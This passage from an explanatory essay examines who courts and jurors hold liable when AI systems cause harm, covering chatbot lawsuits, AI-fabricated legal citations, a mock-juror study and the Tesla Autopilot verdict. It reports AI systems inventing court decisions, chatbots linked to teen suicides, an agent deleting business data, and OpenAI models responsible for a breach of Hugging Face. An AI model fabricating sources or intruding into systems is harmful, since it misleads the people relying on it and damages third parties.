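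American discrimination law covers an employer's "agents", meaning those who act on its behalf, as well as the employer itself. In July 2024 the federal judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was such an agent. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday a job their own staff used to do, rejecting some applicants and recommending others. A recruitment firm that did this with human staff would be an agent, and on this theory Workday was one too, even though it allegedly used software.

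This reasoning does not make every software maker an agent. An employer who sorts applicants in a spreadsheet still chooses the sorting rule and has delegated nothing to the spreadsheet's maker.

Lin also warned that distinguishing between human and "software decisionmakers" could badly weaken discrimination law. She described the software as making decisions, but used that description to extend a company's responsibility. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

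Schneier goes further and argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If a company is liable for false summaries by human writers, he argues, it should not escape liability by replacing them with AI. His argument about incentives is sound, but the legal comparison could give companies a new defence. A human agent has limited authority and can exceed it, so companies might argue that their chatbots had exceeded theirs. That would be harder to argue if courts treated the software as the company's tool, as the Hamm judges did.

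### Chatbots and deaths

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which offers conversations with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer killed himself in February 2024. The company said that its chatbots' output was speech, which its users had a constitutional right to receive.

The label matters because American law treats harmful products and harmful speech very differently. If the app is a product, a family can argue that its design was defective, for instance because it lacked proper protections for children. If the output is speech, the claim resembles suing a novelist over a reader's suicide, which courts seldom allow. In a preliminary ruling in May 2025, the federal judge Anne Conway would not yet treat the output as protected speech. She let Garcia pursue product claims about the app's design, but not about the ideas expressed in the conversations. That distinction would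 be difficult to apply at trial, because a chatbot's design affects nearly everything it writes.

No trial followed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died in April 2025 aged 16, sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI attributed the harm partly to Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT and did not blame the chatbot itself. It pointed out that its terms required parental consent for users under 18 and prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

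Either side can use that number. It suggests that a safeguard was working, but also that the software repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued. The misuse argument depends on what OpenAI could foresee. A manufacturer has a stronger excuse when someone uses its product in a bizarre way than when a teenager confides in a chatbot that many teenagers use.

According to Stan (2026), *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, OpenAI faced more than 20 lawsuits by June 2026. Florida had become the first American state to sue the company, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to mass shootings and suicides. Stan also reports that courts had rejected attempts to apply Section 230, the law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. That protection is a poor fit for a chatbot's answers because the company's own system generates them.

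In October, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described the legal fights over AI as "in discovery and headed toward juries". Discovery is when each side must hand over documents. VandeHei and Allen expect AI companies' public warnings about their own products to become evidence that the companies foresaw the harm. The companies can reply that the warnings show how seriously they took the risk. If the warnings hurt the companies in court, their lawyers will probably advise executives to give fewer, which would leave the public less informed.

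### Lawyers who trusted the machine

Lawyers have also blamed AI for their own mistakes. Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, including names and quotations, and some lawyers have cited them in court filings without checking. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in one opening brief were fabricated. The lawyer said he had used ChatGPT to improve his writing and had not known it might make things up. The court fined him $10,000.

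Other judges have decided that fines are too weak. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, removed three lawyers from a case and publicly reprimanded them over invented citations that one of them had taken from ChatGPT. But in *Fletcher v. Experian*, in February 2026, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and indicated that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more open about what happened.

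Expert witnesses have made the same mistake. Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, gave evidence in defence of a Minnesota law against deepfakes. His statement cited articles that did not exist, and he said GPT-4o had generated the references. In January 2025 the judge in *Kohls v. Ellison* accepted that Hancock had not meant to deceive anyone but excluded his statement.

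In 2025, while defending Anthropic in a copyright case brought by music publishers, the company's lawyers blamed its own model, Claude, for a faulty citation in an expert's statement. They said Claude had put the wrong title and authors on a real article while formatting the citation. The judge struck out the affected passage.

Unlike Aesthetify, the lawyers mostly explained how the error had arisen without denying that checking was their job. Judges could accept that the chatbot caused the error and still punish the person who signed the document. Each widely reported case has also weakened the excuse of ignorance, which is hardly credible from a lawyer in 2026.

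### Where judges differ

The judges in these disputes asked which person or company controlled the system or had a duty to check its work, and none treated the machine as a separate wrongdoer. California has since barred defendants in civil cases from using the defence that AI "autonomously caused the harm", though the law firm Baker Botts, in *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, describes that defence as "always legally questionable".

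Judges disagree more about how careless a company must have been. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may be holding companies "effectively" strictly liable (liable even without carelessness) for chatbots on their own websites. That describes the practical result in *Moffatt* fairly well. Rivers formally required carelessness, but he found it without examining how Air Canada had tested its chatbot, and the airline had offered no evidence about the testing. The German rulings are weaker support because German courts can order a company to stop a wrongful statement without finding the company at fault, and such an order costs much less than compensation for a death. DLA Piper had found no similar American decision by June 2026.

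The other open question is how much fault lies with the user. Judges in Vancouver, Hamm and Munich refused to make ordinary users responsible for checking what a company's system told them. OpenAI's misuse argument is different because the company blames the user for how he used ChatGPT rather than for believing it. A jury could reject the idea that ChatGPT acted alone and still assign part of the fault to the person who died.

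## How jurors apportion fault

When a lawsuit over a chatbot or a partly automated car goes to trial in the United States, jurors usually assign each party a percentage of the fault. Under the comparative fault rules that most states apply, the victim's own share reduces the compensation.

Suppose a contractor uses an AI agent to tidy up a small firm's files, and the agent deletes records worth $100,000. The jurors assign 50% of the fault to the contractor, 30% to the company that deployed the agent and 20% to the firm, which kept no backups. The firm bears $20,000 of the loss and can claim the remaining $80,000 from the other two.

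How much the firm receives depends on the liability rule and on which defendants can pay. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the deployer owes $30,000 and the contractor $50,000. If the contractor is bankrupt, the firm gets just $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the firm can collect the whole $80,000 from the deployer, which must then try to recover $50,000 from the contractor.

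Some rules also deny the victim any compensation once their share of fault reaches a threshold. A few states keep contributory negligence, under which a victim with any fault gets nothing. A more common compromise bars only victims whose share reaches 50%, or 51% in some states. With a 50% bar, the firm would get $51,000 if the jurors assigned it 49% of the fault and nothing if they assigned it 50%.

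The agent gets no percentage because it is not a legal person. Since the percentages must add up to 100, jurors who mainly blame the agent have to give its share to somebody else.

### Where the machine's share goes

Nobody can tell from a real verdict whether the jurors blamed an AI system, because the verdict form does not list AI systems. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. They wanted to measure what they call blame leakage, in which blame shifts from an AI system to its user or victim, rather than its deployer, when jurors cannot assign fault to the system.

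Each participant judged two of four stories. In the first, a fake kidnapping used a cloned voice. In the second, a user passed on an AI weight-loss plan to a friend with kidney problems. In the third, an author's confidential manuscript leaked after an editor gave it to an AI system. In the fourth, an AI system deleted business data from a shared server.

Before they began, participants learned three tests for legal fault. The party must have acted without reasonable care, the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and harm of that kind must have been foreseeable. The experiment then had three phases:

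1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system.
2. They learned that the AI system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and divided the 100% again among the remaining three.
3. They learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and divided the fault once more while a calculator on the screen showed the result.

In the first phase, 69 of the 190 participants who passed a comprehension check on both stories (36%) gave the AI system some fault in at least one of them. Across 389 judgements of individual stories, 97 (25%) blamed the AI. The share was 40% for the manuscript story and 37% for the deleted data, but only 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the weight-loss plan. Nguyen and colleagues had written the manuscript and data stories so that the deployer also helped to cause the harm. People may therefore blame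 an AI system alongside its deployer as well as instead of it, though the stories differed in other ways too.

Participants who blamed the AI thought of it in different ways. One gave it 65% of the fault for the lost data because it had acted "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. Another gave it 20% for leaking the manuscript, but thought it was "up to the deployer to teach it" not to.

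Seeing AI as human-like explained very little of this. At the end, participants rated the agency and experience of the AI systems they used in daily life. The fault they assigned to the AI correlated at 0.12 with agency and 0.11 with experience, and neither correlation differed clearly from zero. The measure was rough, because participants rated familiar chatbots rather than the systems in the stories, and 66% answered zero to both questions about feeling. Still, the results rule out a strong link. A juror can apparently conclude that a program failed to take reasonable care without attributing much of a mind to it.

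### Two ways to measure the leak

To measure leakage, Nguyen and colleagues needed to decide where the AI's share ought to go. Their absolute measure assumes that the deployer should take all of it, so any net increase for the victim and the user counts as a leak:

absolute leakage = (victim's new share − victim's old share) + (user's new share − user's old share)

Their proportional measure assumes that everyone's share should grow in proportion once the AI drops out, and counts only what the victim and the user receive beyond that:

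rescaled share = 100 × old share ÷ (100 − AI's old share)

proportional leakage = (victim's new share − victim's rescaled share) + (user's new share − user's rescaled share)

Three participants happened to give identical answers about the leaked manuscript in the first phase, assigning 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Excluding the AI and rescaling the other shares to total 100% gives the victim 11.8%, the deployer 47.1% and the user 41.2%. Their answers differed in the second phase. The last two columns below apply their answers to a $100,000 loss under comparative fault and several liability.

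| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage | Victim can claim | If the user has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | 0 points | −8 points | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 points | 0 points | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 points | 17 points | $75,000 | $30,000 |

P167 gave the AI's whole share to the deployer. P099 wrote that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility" and raised everyone's share in proportion, which counts as a leak by the absolute measure but not by the proportional one. P033 moved blame to the victim and the user by either measure, and that apportionment would leave the victim with up to $25,000 less than P167's.

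Ignoring very small changes, Nguyen and colleagues found absolute leakage in 71 of the 97 records that blamed the AI (73%). The blame went only to the user in 31 of these, only to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. They found proportional leakage in 26 of 95 records (27%), excluding two that had nothing to rescale because the AI had all the fault. The blame went only to the user in 13 of these 26, only to the victim in 10 and to both in three.

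Whether the absolute or the proportional percentage matters depends on what the AI is supposed to resemble. If it resembles an employee, the absolute measure is right, because an employer answers for an employee's whole share. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a 2021 Pennsylvania case, jurors assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%. The proportional measure is closer to American practice if the AI resembles a separate wrongdoer who cannot pay. In 1983, a California court accounted for a missing party by raising the remaining shares from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%.

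A company's own chatbot is more like an employee than an insolvent stranger, because the company chose to put it to work and profits from it, while the stranger has no such connection to the other defendants. But not every participant who departed from the employee comparison was unreasonable. In the kidnapping and weight-loss stories, the deployer had done nothing to cause the harm, and participants had just learned that fault requires carelessness. Participants who took those instructions seriously had little reason to assign the AI's share of the fault to the deployer.

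The word "leakage" also suggests that the same blame moved from one party to another, which the experiment cannot show. P033 raised the combined share of the victim and the user by 25 points after assigning only 15 to the AI, so this participant must also have lowered the deployer's share. Everyone lost the option of blaming the AI at the same moment, and no comparison group simply answered the same question twice, so it is hard to know how much people would have changed their answers anyway.

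In a real trial, moreover, nobody gives jurors the option of blaming the AI and then takes it away. Listing the AI may have encouraged some participants to see it as a possible wrongdoer. A stronger test would randomly give half the participants a form that never mentioned the AI and compare the two groups' final awards to the victim.

The participants were not typical jurors either. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and 94 of the 312 people who opened the survey did not finish it. They also decided alone, so no fellow juror could correct someone who treated the victim unfairly.

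### Do jurors adjust fault to reach the right sum?

A juror who knows that a victim with 50% of the fault gets nothing has a reason to write 49%. The third phase tested whether people do this. About a third of participants learned only rules without a threshold. Each of the others learned one of four rules with a threshold: joint and several liability, contributory negligence, the 50% bar, or a rule that makes a defendant liable for everything once its share reaches 51%.

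Few participants moved across a threshold. People who knew about one crossed it in 10 of 258 records (3.9%), compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) for people who did not. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Together they raised the share of results favouring the victim by 3.9 percentage points, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 7.6 points.

Of the few participants who crossed a threshold, none of those who gave reasons acknowledged the rule or its effect on the money. One cut the victim's share from 50% to 49% and repeated their earlier reasons. Another raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, which was not in the story. A third cut the victim's share from 20% to zero after deciding that the victim could not have foreseen what the editor would do.

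Participants may not have noticed that they wanted the victim to be paid, but they also had a reason to hide it. They earned an extra dollar for each explanation that ranked among the most persuasive 30%, and they might have thought that admitting this motive would be unpersuasive.

The experiment was also a weak test of contributory negligence, the harshest of the rules. Only 23% of the relevant records had started with a victim's share of fault between 1% and 20%, the range where a small change could preserve the victim's compensation. Thresholds may matter more in real trials. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which Eli Best and John Donohue found that juries were less likely to assign a victim more than 50% of the fault in states where doing so left the victim with no compensation. States differ in other ways too, so the rule may not be the cause.

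From these results, Nguyen and colleagues argue for joint and several liability whenever careless deployers and users of generative AI cause harm together, which would go further than Colorado's new law on dividing fault between developers and deployers. The rule would help a victim if jurors shifted blame to a user who couldn't pay, but not if they shifted it to the victim. It would also do nothing unless jurors found the deployer at least slightly at fault. The deployer was assigned no fault in 88% of the records that tested this rule. That was mostly by design, since those records came from the two stories in which the deployer had not contributed to the harm, but it shows how narrow the protection would be.

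### Doctors who follow or reject a machine's advice

In hospitals, AI often advises a doctor instead of acting by itself, so jurors have to judge what the doctor did with the advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four stories in which a treatment harmed a patient. The AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation.

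When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, a doctor who rejected the advice and gave standard care got no similar protection. Contrary advice from an AI therefore seems to weaken a doctor's defence that most colleagues would have done the same.

An AI system can also provide evidence against the doctor. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues told mock jurors about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. The jurors sided with the patient more often if an AI system had found the problem than if the AI had also missed it. But a radiologist whose AI had also missed the problem did not fare clearly better than one who had used no AI. Telling jurors how often the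 system made mistakes could make them more lenient.

That information matters because a system that flags every scan will catch every tumour, so whenever a radiologist misses one, it will look as if they ignored a correct warning. Jurors who hear only about that warning are likely to treat the machine as an oracle. Doctors who expect this have a reason to follow the machine's advice even against their better judgement, so fear of lawsuits could encourage automation bias.

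Participants in both experiments judged the doctor's responsibility. The results do not show how they would have divided fault if the hospital that bought the system or the company that made it had also been a defendant. Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking stories showed how much the option to blame another party can matter.

### What Tesla promised and what the driver believed

In August 2025 a Miami jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* had to divide the fault for a death between a careless driver and the company that made his car. Judge Beth Bloom had set out the facts before the trial, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

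On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the driver assistance system Autopilot switched on. He was pressing the accelerator to drive at 62 miles per hour, faster than the 45 that the cruise control allowed on that road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

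The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the parked SUV and a pedestrian, but it did not sound a warning or apply the emergency brakes. McGee's foot on the accelerator overrode part of the system. But he never pressed it more than a fifth of the way down, unlike the driver in the 2026 Texas crash, who pressed it to the floor. Both sides agreed that Autopilot was still at least partly engaged, but they disagreed about whether the emergency brakes could still have worked.

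Tesla had encouraged people to expect a great deal of Autopilot. A caption in one of its commercials read "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." Tesla staged parts of the commercial, and a car crashed during filming. In 2016 Elon Musk called autonomous driving "basically a solved problem" and said that the radar should make a car brake for any dense object, even an alien spaceship. Two days before the crash in this case, he predicted that human intervention would make driving less safe by the following year at the latest.

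US safety regulators later concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading because it suggests that the driver is not in control. There was less evidence that it confused ordinary drivers. In a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, about 7%, thought the car could drive itself. Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the victims, admitted that she had no scientific study showing that the name confused people.

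McGee did not think the car could drive itself. He testified that he knew he had to watch the road and that Autopilot would not stop at stop signs, but he expected it to brake for a parked car. He told the jury, "I trusted the technology too much" (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). He relied on Autopilot for less than the advertisements encouraged, and it failed in one of the situations that Musk had described.

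Tesla's records made McGee look worse but did little to help the company. In the three months he had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning the system on again. The owner's manual said to use automatic steering only on highways and similar roads, with a fully attentive driver. Yet Tesla let drivers turn it on elsewhere, and did not significantly restrict McGee's use after the repeated lockouts.

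### How advertising became evidence of a defect

Nobody showed that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's predictions, and he did not think Musk had influenced his decision to buy the car. That would normally be a serious problem for a false advertising claim. Fortune (2025) reported that Bloom dismissed the negligent misrepresentation claim before the trial, along with a claim that Tesla had built the car wrongly. The jurors still had to decide whether the design was defective and whether Tesla had given adequate warnings.

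Tesla's promises became relevant again in deciding whether its product was defective. One test Florida courts use is whether a product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, and a company's public statements help shape those expectations. The test concerns consumers in general, so McGee did not need to have heard the statements himself. If a company presents its product as an oracle, those statements can therefore become evidence against it after an accident.

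According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal, the victims' lawyers argued that the car lacked a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not standard in 2019, and that braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for imaginary threats and cause crashes behind it. Its objection to the braking is fair, but its case against the block is much weaker, because the block would have stopped the system from steering on a road where Tesla told drivers in the manual not to use it.

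### How 33% became $243 million

The jurors gave McGee 67% of the fault and Tesla 33%. They valued the loss to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million and Angulo's at $70 million, Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* reports, and then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and do not compensate anyone. Tesla owed its share of the compensation and all of the punitive damages:

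33% × ($59 million + $70 million) + $200 million = $242.57 million

McGee had already settled with the victims and was not a defendant, but the jurors still had to assign him a percentage of the fault. His 67% share of the compensation came to $86.4 million, which Tesla did not have to pay. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) presents the verdict as a warning that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver may not work. The strategy worked rather well on compensation, where it removed two-thirds of the amount, but it did not prevent the punitive damages, which made up more than four-fifths of the award against Tesla.

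An earlier jury cleared Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver, who was suing, had been drinking, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides Leon and Angulo, by contrast, had been standing beside a parked car. Jurors may be more willing to find fault with a carmaker when the person suing did nothing wrong, although two trials with different evidence cannot establish that.

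### Did Elon Musk's words mislead the jury?

Four weeks after the verdict, Tesla (2025) filed a motion asking Bloom to overturn it or order a new trial. It complained, among other things, that the victims' lawyers had talked too much about Musk. Bloom had allowed statements about Autopilot in general because they could show what an ordinary buyer would expect, but had excluded predictions about fully self-driving cars. Tesla argued that the lawyers repeatedly ignored this limit and used Musk's predictions to make the jurors angry.

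The complaint has some substance. A prediction about next year's cars is poor evidence of what a buyer would expect from a car already on the road. Hanson Bridgett reports that Bloom criticised the lawyers for taking Musk's statements out of context in a "misleading" and "manipulative" way. Tesla says she also ruled at the end of the evidence that the statements could not justify punitive damages, because McGee had never heard them, and that the lawyers still opened their closing argument with them.

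But Tesla's argument is awkward because it implies that Musk's words could sway a jury without affecting what consumers expected. That is possible, since jurors heard the statements one after another from a skilled lawyer and most drivers did not. Still, a company that advertises through its chief executive cannot reasonably expect a court to leave him out of the case.

Tesla also objected to claims that it had hidden data from the crash, calling the claims irrelevant and inflammatory. In October 2025, Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations after an independent researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the victims did not exist, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

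In February 2026 Bloom refused to change the verdict. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla, which had turned down a $60 million settlement offer, appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court.

In July 2026, while the appeal was pending, business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla. The states want the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation Tesla owes. That limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million, and the total to about $170 million.

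Tesla's best argument may be that there should be no punitive damages at all. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to let the family of another crash victim seek such damages, noting that Autopilot met industry standards and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers. Bloom had treated that case as different, partly because it seemed to contain no evidence that Tesla knew of the dangers or could have fixed them. Tesla says the evidence in the two cases was practically the same.

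### Why the verdict does not reveal the jurors' reasons

A verdict form records what jurors decided but not why. This jury found that a defect and McGee's negligence had both caused the harm, and filled in percentages and sums of money. The jurors could have reached 33% because the car did not brake, because Tesla let McGee use Autopilot on the wrong sort of road, or because they thought the warnings were inadequate. Or they could have disagreed about all of this and compromised on a third.

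Tesla argues that because nobody can tell which theory the jurors accepted, it should get a new trial if even one theory lacked enough evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that campaigns for free enterprise, makes a similar point about the punitive damages, noting that the jurors made no specific findings about how blameworthy Tesla was. Under Bloom's instructions, they could award those damages only if they found Tesla at least grossly negligent, but they did not have to identify the conduct they were punishing.

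None of the jurors, who deliberated for seven hours, seems to have explained the verdict publicly, and people on each side have offered explanations that suit them. Tesla blames the verdict on the references to Musk, the claims about missing data and evidence of other accidents. Cummings, a witness at the trial, told reporters that she thought the jurors awarded punitive damages because Tesla had covered up data.

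The verdict form also doesn't show whether jurors assigned some of Autopilot's blame to McGee. It listed only McGee and Tesla, so jurors who faulted the software had to assign its share to one of them. If they treated Autopilot as Tesla's product, its failures are part of Tesla's 33%. If some saw it as a separate helper that McGee should have supervised better, part of its share may be in his 67%. Separate questions about each alleged defect would have narrowed the possibilities, but only the jurors could say how much of McGee's share they had first wanted to assign to the car.

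## What incidents do to the public's sense of risk

Most people see only a headline about an accident, not the days of evidence that jurors hear, and they may use that headline to judge machines that had nothing to do with the accident. Someone who reads that an Uber test car killed a pedestrian may refuse a ride in another company's car years later. If enough people react this way, one failure could lead a country to see AI in general as a culprit rather than an oracle.

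Research on risk and experiments on algorithms both suggest how incidents could change the public's sense of risk. It is harder to establish whether they do, because national surveys were rarely running at the right time.

### Accidents as warnings

Some accidents alarm people far more than one would expect from the number of victims. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, explained this by an accident's signal value, or how much people think it reveals about future accidents. A train crash can kill dozens without changing many minds, because people think they understand the dangers of trains. His main contrasting example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It killed nobody, but many people took it as a sign that the experts did not have reactors under control, and the nuclear industry faced stricter regulation and public opposition as a result.

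Slovic drew on studies in which people rated 81 hazards on qualities such as how new, controllable and deadly they seemed. The ratings mostly reflected how much people dreaded a hazard and how unfamiliar or poorly understood it was. Accidents have the most signal value, meaning people take them as a warning of further trouble, when the hazard scores high on both, as nuclear power did. Slovic concluded that it may be worth spending more to prevent such accidents than their direct costs would justify.

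It isn't necessarily irrational to react to what an incident suggests about future risk rather than to its death toll. The Tempe crash caused one of more than 36,000 deaths on American roads in 2018, but it exposed software that could not keep track of a woman crossing a road, and every car running that software had the same weakness. An incident can also suggest the wrong cause. Early suspicion of Tesla's software after the 2026 crash in Katy, Texas, seems to have been mistaken.

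### From one algorithm to another

People also generalize from one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than from one person's failure to other people. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) named this effect in *Algorithmic Transference* and tested it in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. Dietvorst and colleagues had measured whether people lose confidence in a model after watching it err, while Longoni and colleagues asked about a different system, which had made no mistakes that participants knew of.

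In one experiment, 205 Americans read a news article based on a real case in which Arkansas cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the cut and others that a person had. They then rated how likely it was that an algorithm, or a person, doing the same job in Kentucky would make wrong calculations, on a scale from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely). The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person.

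The gap was about the same when 300 people from a nationally representative sample read about British welfare payments (4.81 against 4.30), and when 202 people with a background in technology read about false fraud accusations in Michigan (5.30 against 4.78). In a further experiment, 502 people also took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and those who scored higher showed the effect just as strongly.

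Longoni and colleagues trace the higher expectation of errors from algorithms to people's habit of seeing members of groups they don't belong to as more alike than they are. In the fourth experiment, participants rated algorithms 5.60 out of 7 for similarity and people doing the same work 4.46. This difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected errors. To counter the habit, the researchers told some of another 403 participants that states use different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. The expected failure of the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, which was no longer clearly above the 4.45 for a person.

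Human supervision also reassured people. Participants rated an error at 4.30 when the second algorithm only assisted an official who made the final decision, compared with 5.39 when the algorithm decided alone. That trust may be misplaced if the official stops checking the algorithm's work.

The effect might keep people from getting help they need. Parents who had read about an algorithm's failure said they were less likely to apply for family benefits in a state that used an algorithm. On a scale where 7 meant "unlikely to apply", they averaged 3.97, against 2.93 for parents who had read about a person's failure. But the question was hypothetical, and a family that cannot pay the rent may apply regardless of what it thinks of the software.

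The human versions of the stories were also odd. In one, a single "poorly trained" person miscalculated welfare payments so badly that people across Britain went hungry. Readers could reasonably treat such a person as a rare exception, whereas a faulty program that serves a whole country is ordinary. Because everyone in these comparisons read about a failure, the experiments measure how reactions to algorithms and people differ, but not how much an incident changes people's prior expectations.

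Transference is sometimes reasonable. Longoni and colleagues point out that American agencies buy from many contractors or build their own systems, so a failure in Arkansas is weak evidence that a system in Kentucky will fail. It is much stronger evidence when both states use the same product. Millions of people use the same few chatbots, and a fault in one copy of a chatbot is probably in every copy.

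The kind of task an AI fails at probably also affects how risky people think it is. Marginal Revolution's blog post *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the summary of a study in which people assumed that tasks hard for humans are also hard for AI. They therefore inferred too much from its failures at easy tasks and its successes at hard ones. A car that drives into a parked SUV fails at something almost any driver can do, so people may decide that it can't drive at all. Most people couldn't break into another company's computers, so an incident like the Hugging Face breach could make AI seem both more dangerous and more capable.

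### Fear of self-driving cars after Tempe

AAA, the American motoring organisation, has asked drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the share who were afraid fell from 78% to 63% during 2017, then rose to 73% by April 2018, a few weeks after the death in Tempe.

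| AAA survey | Drivers afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

AAA's *American Trust in Autonomous Vehicle Slips* (2018) attributed the ten-point rise in drivers' fear of self-driving cars between December and April to "high-profile crashes". The timing fits, and the rise is large for four months. Fear also stayed high the following year, at 71% according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*. But fewer drivers were afraid after the Uber crash than in early 2017, before any self-driving car had killed a pedestrian. The crash may have undone a real improvement, or December's figure may have been unusually low. AAA's April survey also cannot separate the effect of the Uber crash from that of a crash in California five days later, which killed the driver of a Tesla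 on Autopilot.

Later figures weaken the case for a simple link between crashes and fear. According to Telematics Wire's *Most Americans remain skeptical of autonomous vehicles* (2024), fear rose 13 points between 2022 and 2023, more than it had after Tempe, though no crash in that period became as famous. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street, but AAA's next survey found slightly less fear than the one before.

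The 2025 figure comes from *AAA*, a report by the local radio station KQAK. In the same report, 26% of drivers were unsure and only 13% would trust such a car. Fear can therefore fall without many more people becoming willing to ride in one.

In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, reported in Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026), 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one. Pew's question differed from AAA's, so this result does not extend AAA's series. Among the few who had ridden in a driverless car, 40% would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of everyone else. A ride may reassure people, but nervous people are also less likely to book one.

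People also have reasons other than crashes to be uneasy about driverless cars. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found Britons the most wary, with 73% uneasy, and *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that they fear job losses most. *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) described the American public as possibly warming to the technology in October, less than four months after the crash in Katy.

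### Opinion of AI in 2026

Several surveys found Americans more hostile to AI in 2026 than a year or two earlier. The breach of Hugging Face that summer cannot explain most of the change, which showed up in interviews conducted before the breach was public. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that its models were responsible.

Public opinion of AI had already worsened by spring 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share of adults who thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), based on interviews in February, found that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one, and that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly.

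Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on research with Bentley University, reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The latest rise returned opinion to about its 2023 level. The article gives no interview dates, so readers cannot tell which events respondents had heard about.

The best evidence on the early summer is Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), because 1,241 people answered the same questions twice. The first round ended on 20 March, and the second ran from 16 June to 19 July, ending two days before OpenAI's admission. Overall, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%. Given the margin of error, the change could be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about two, so the share may not have changed.

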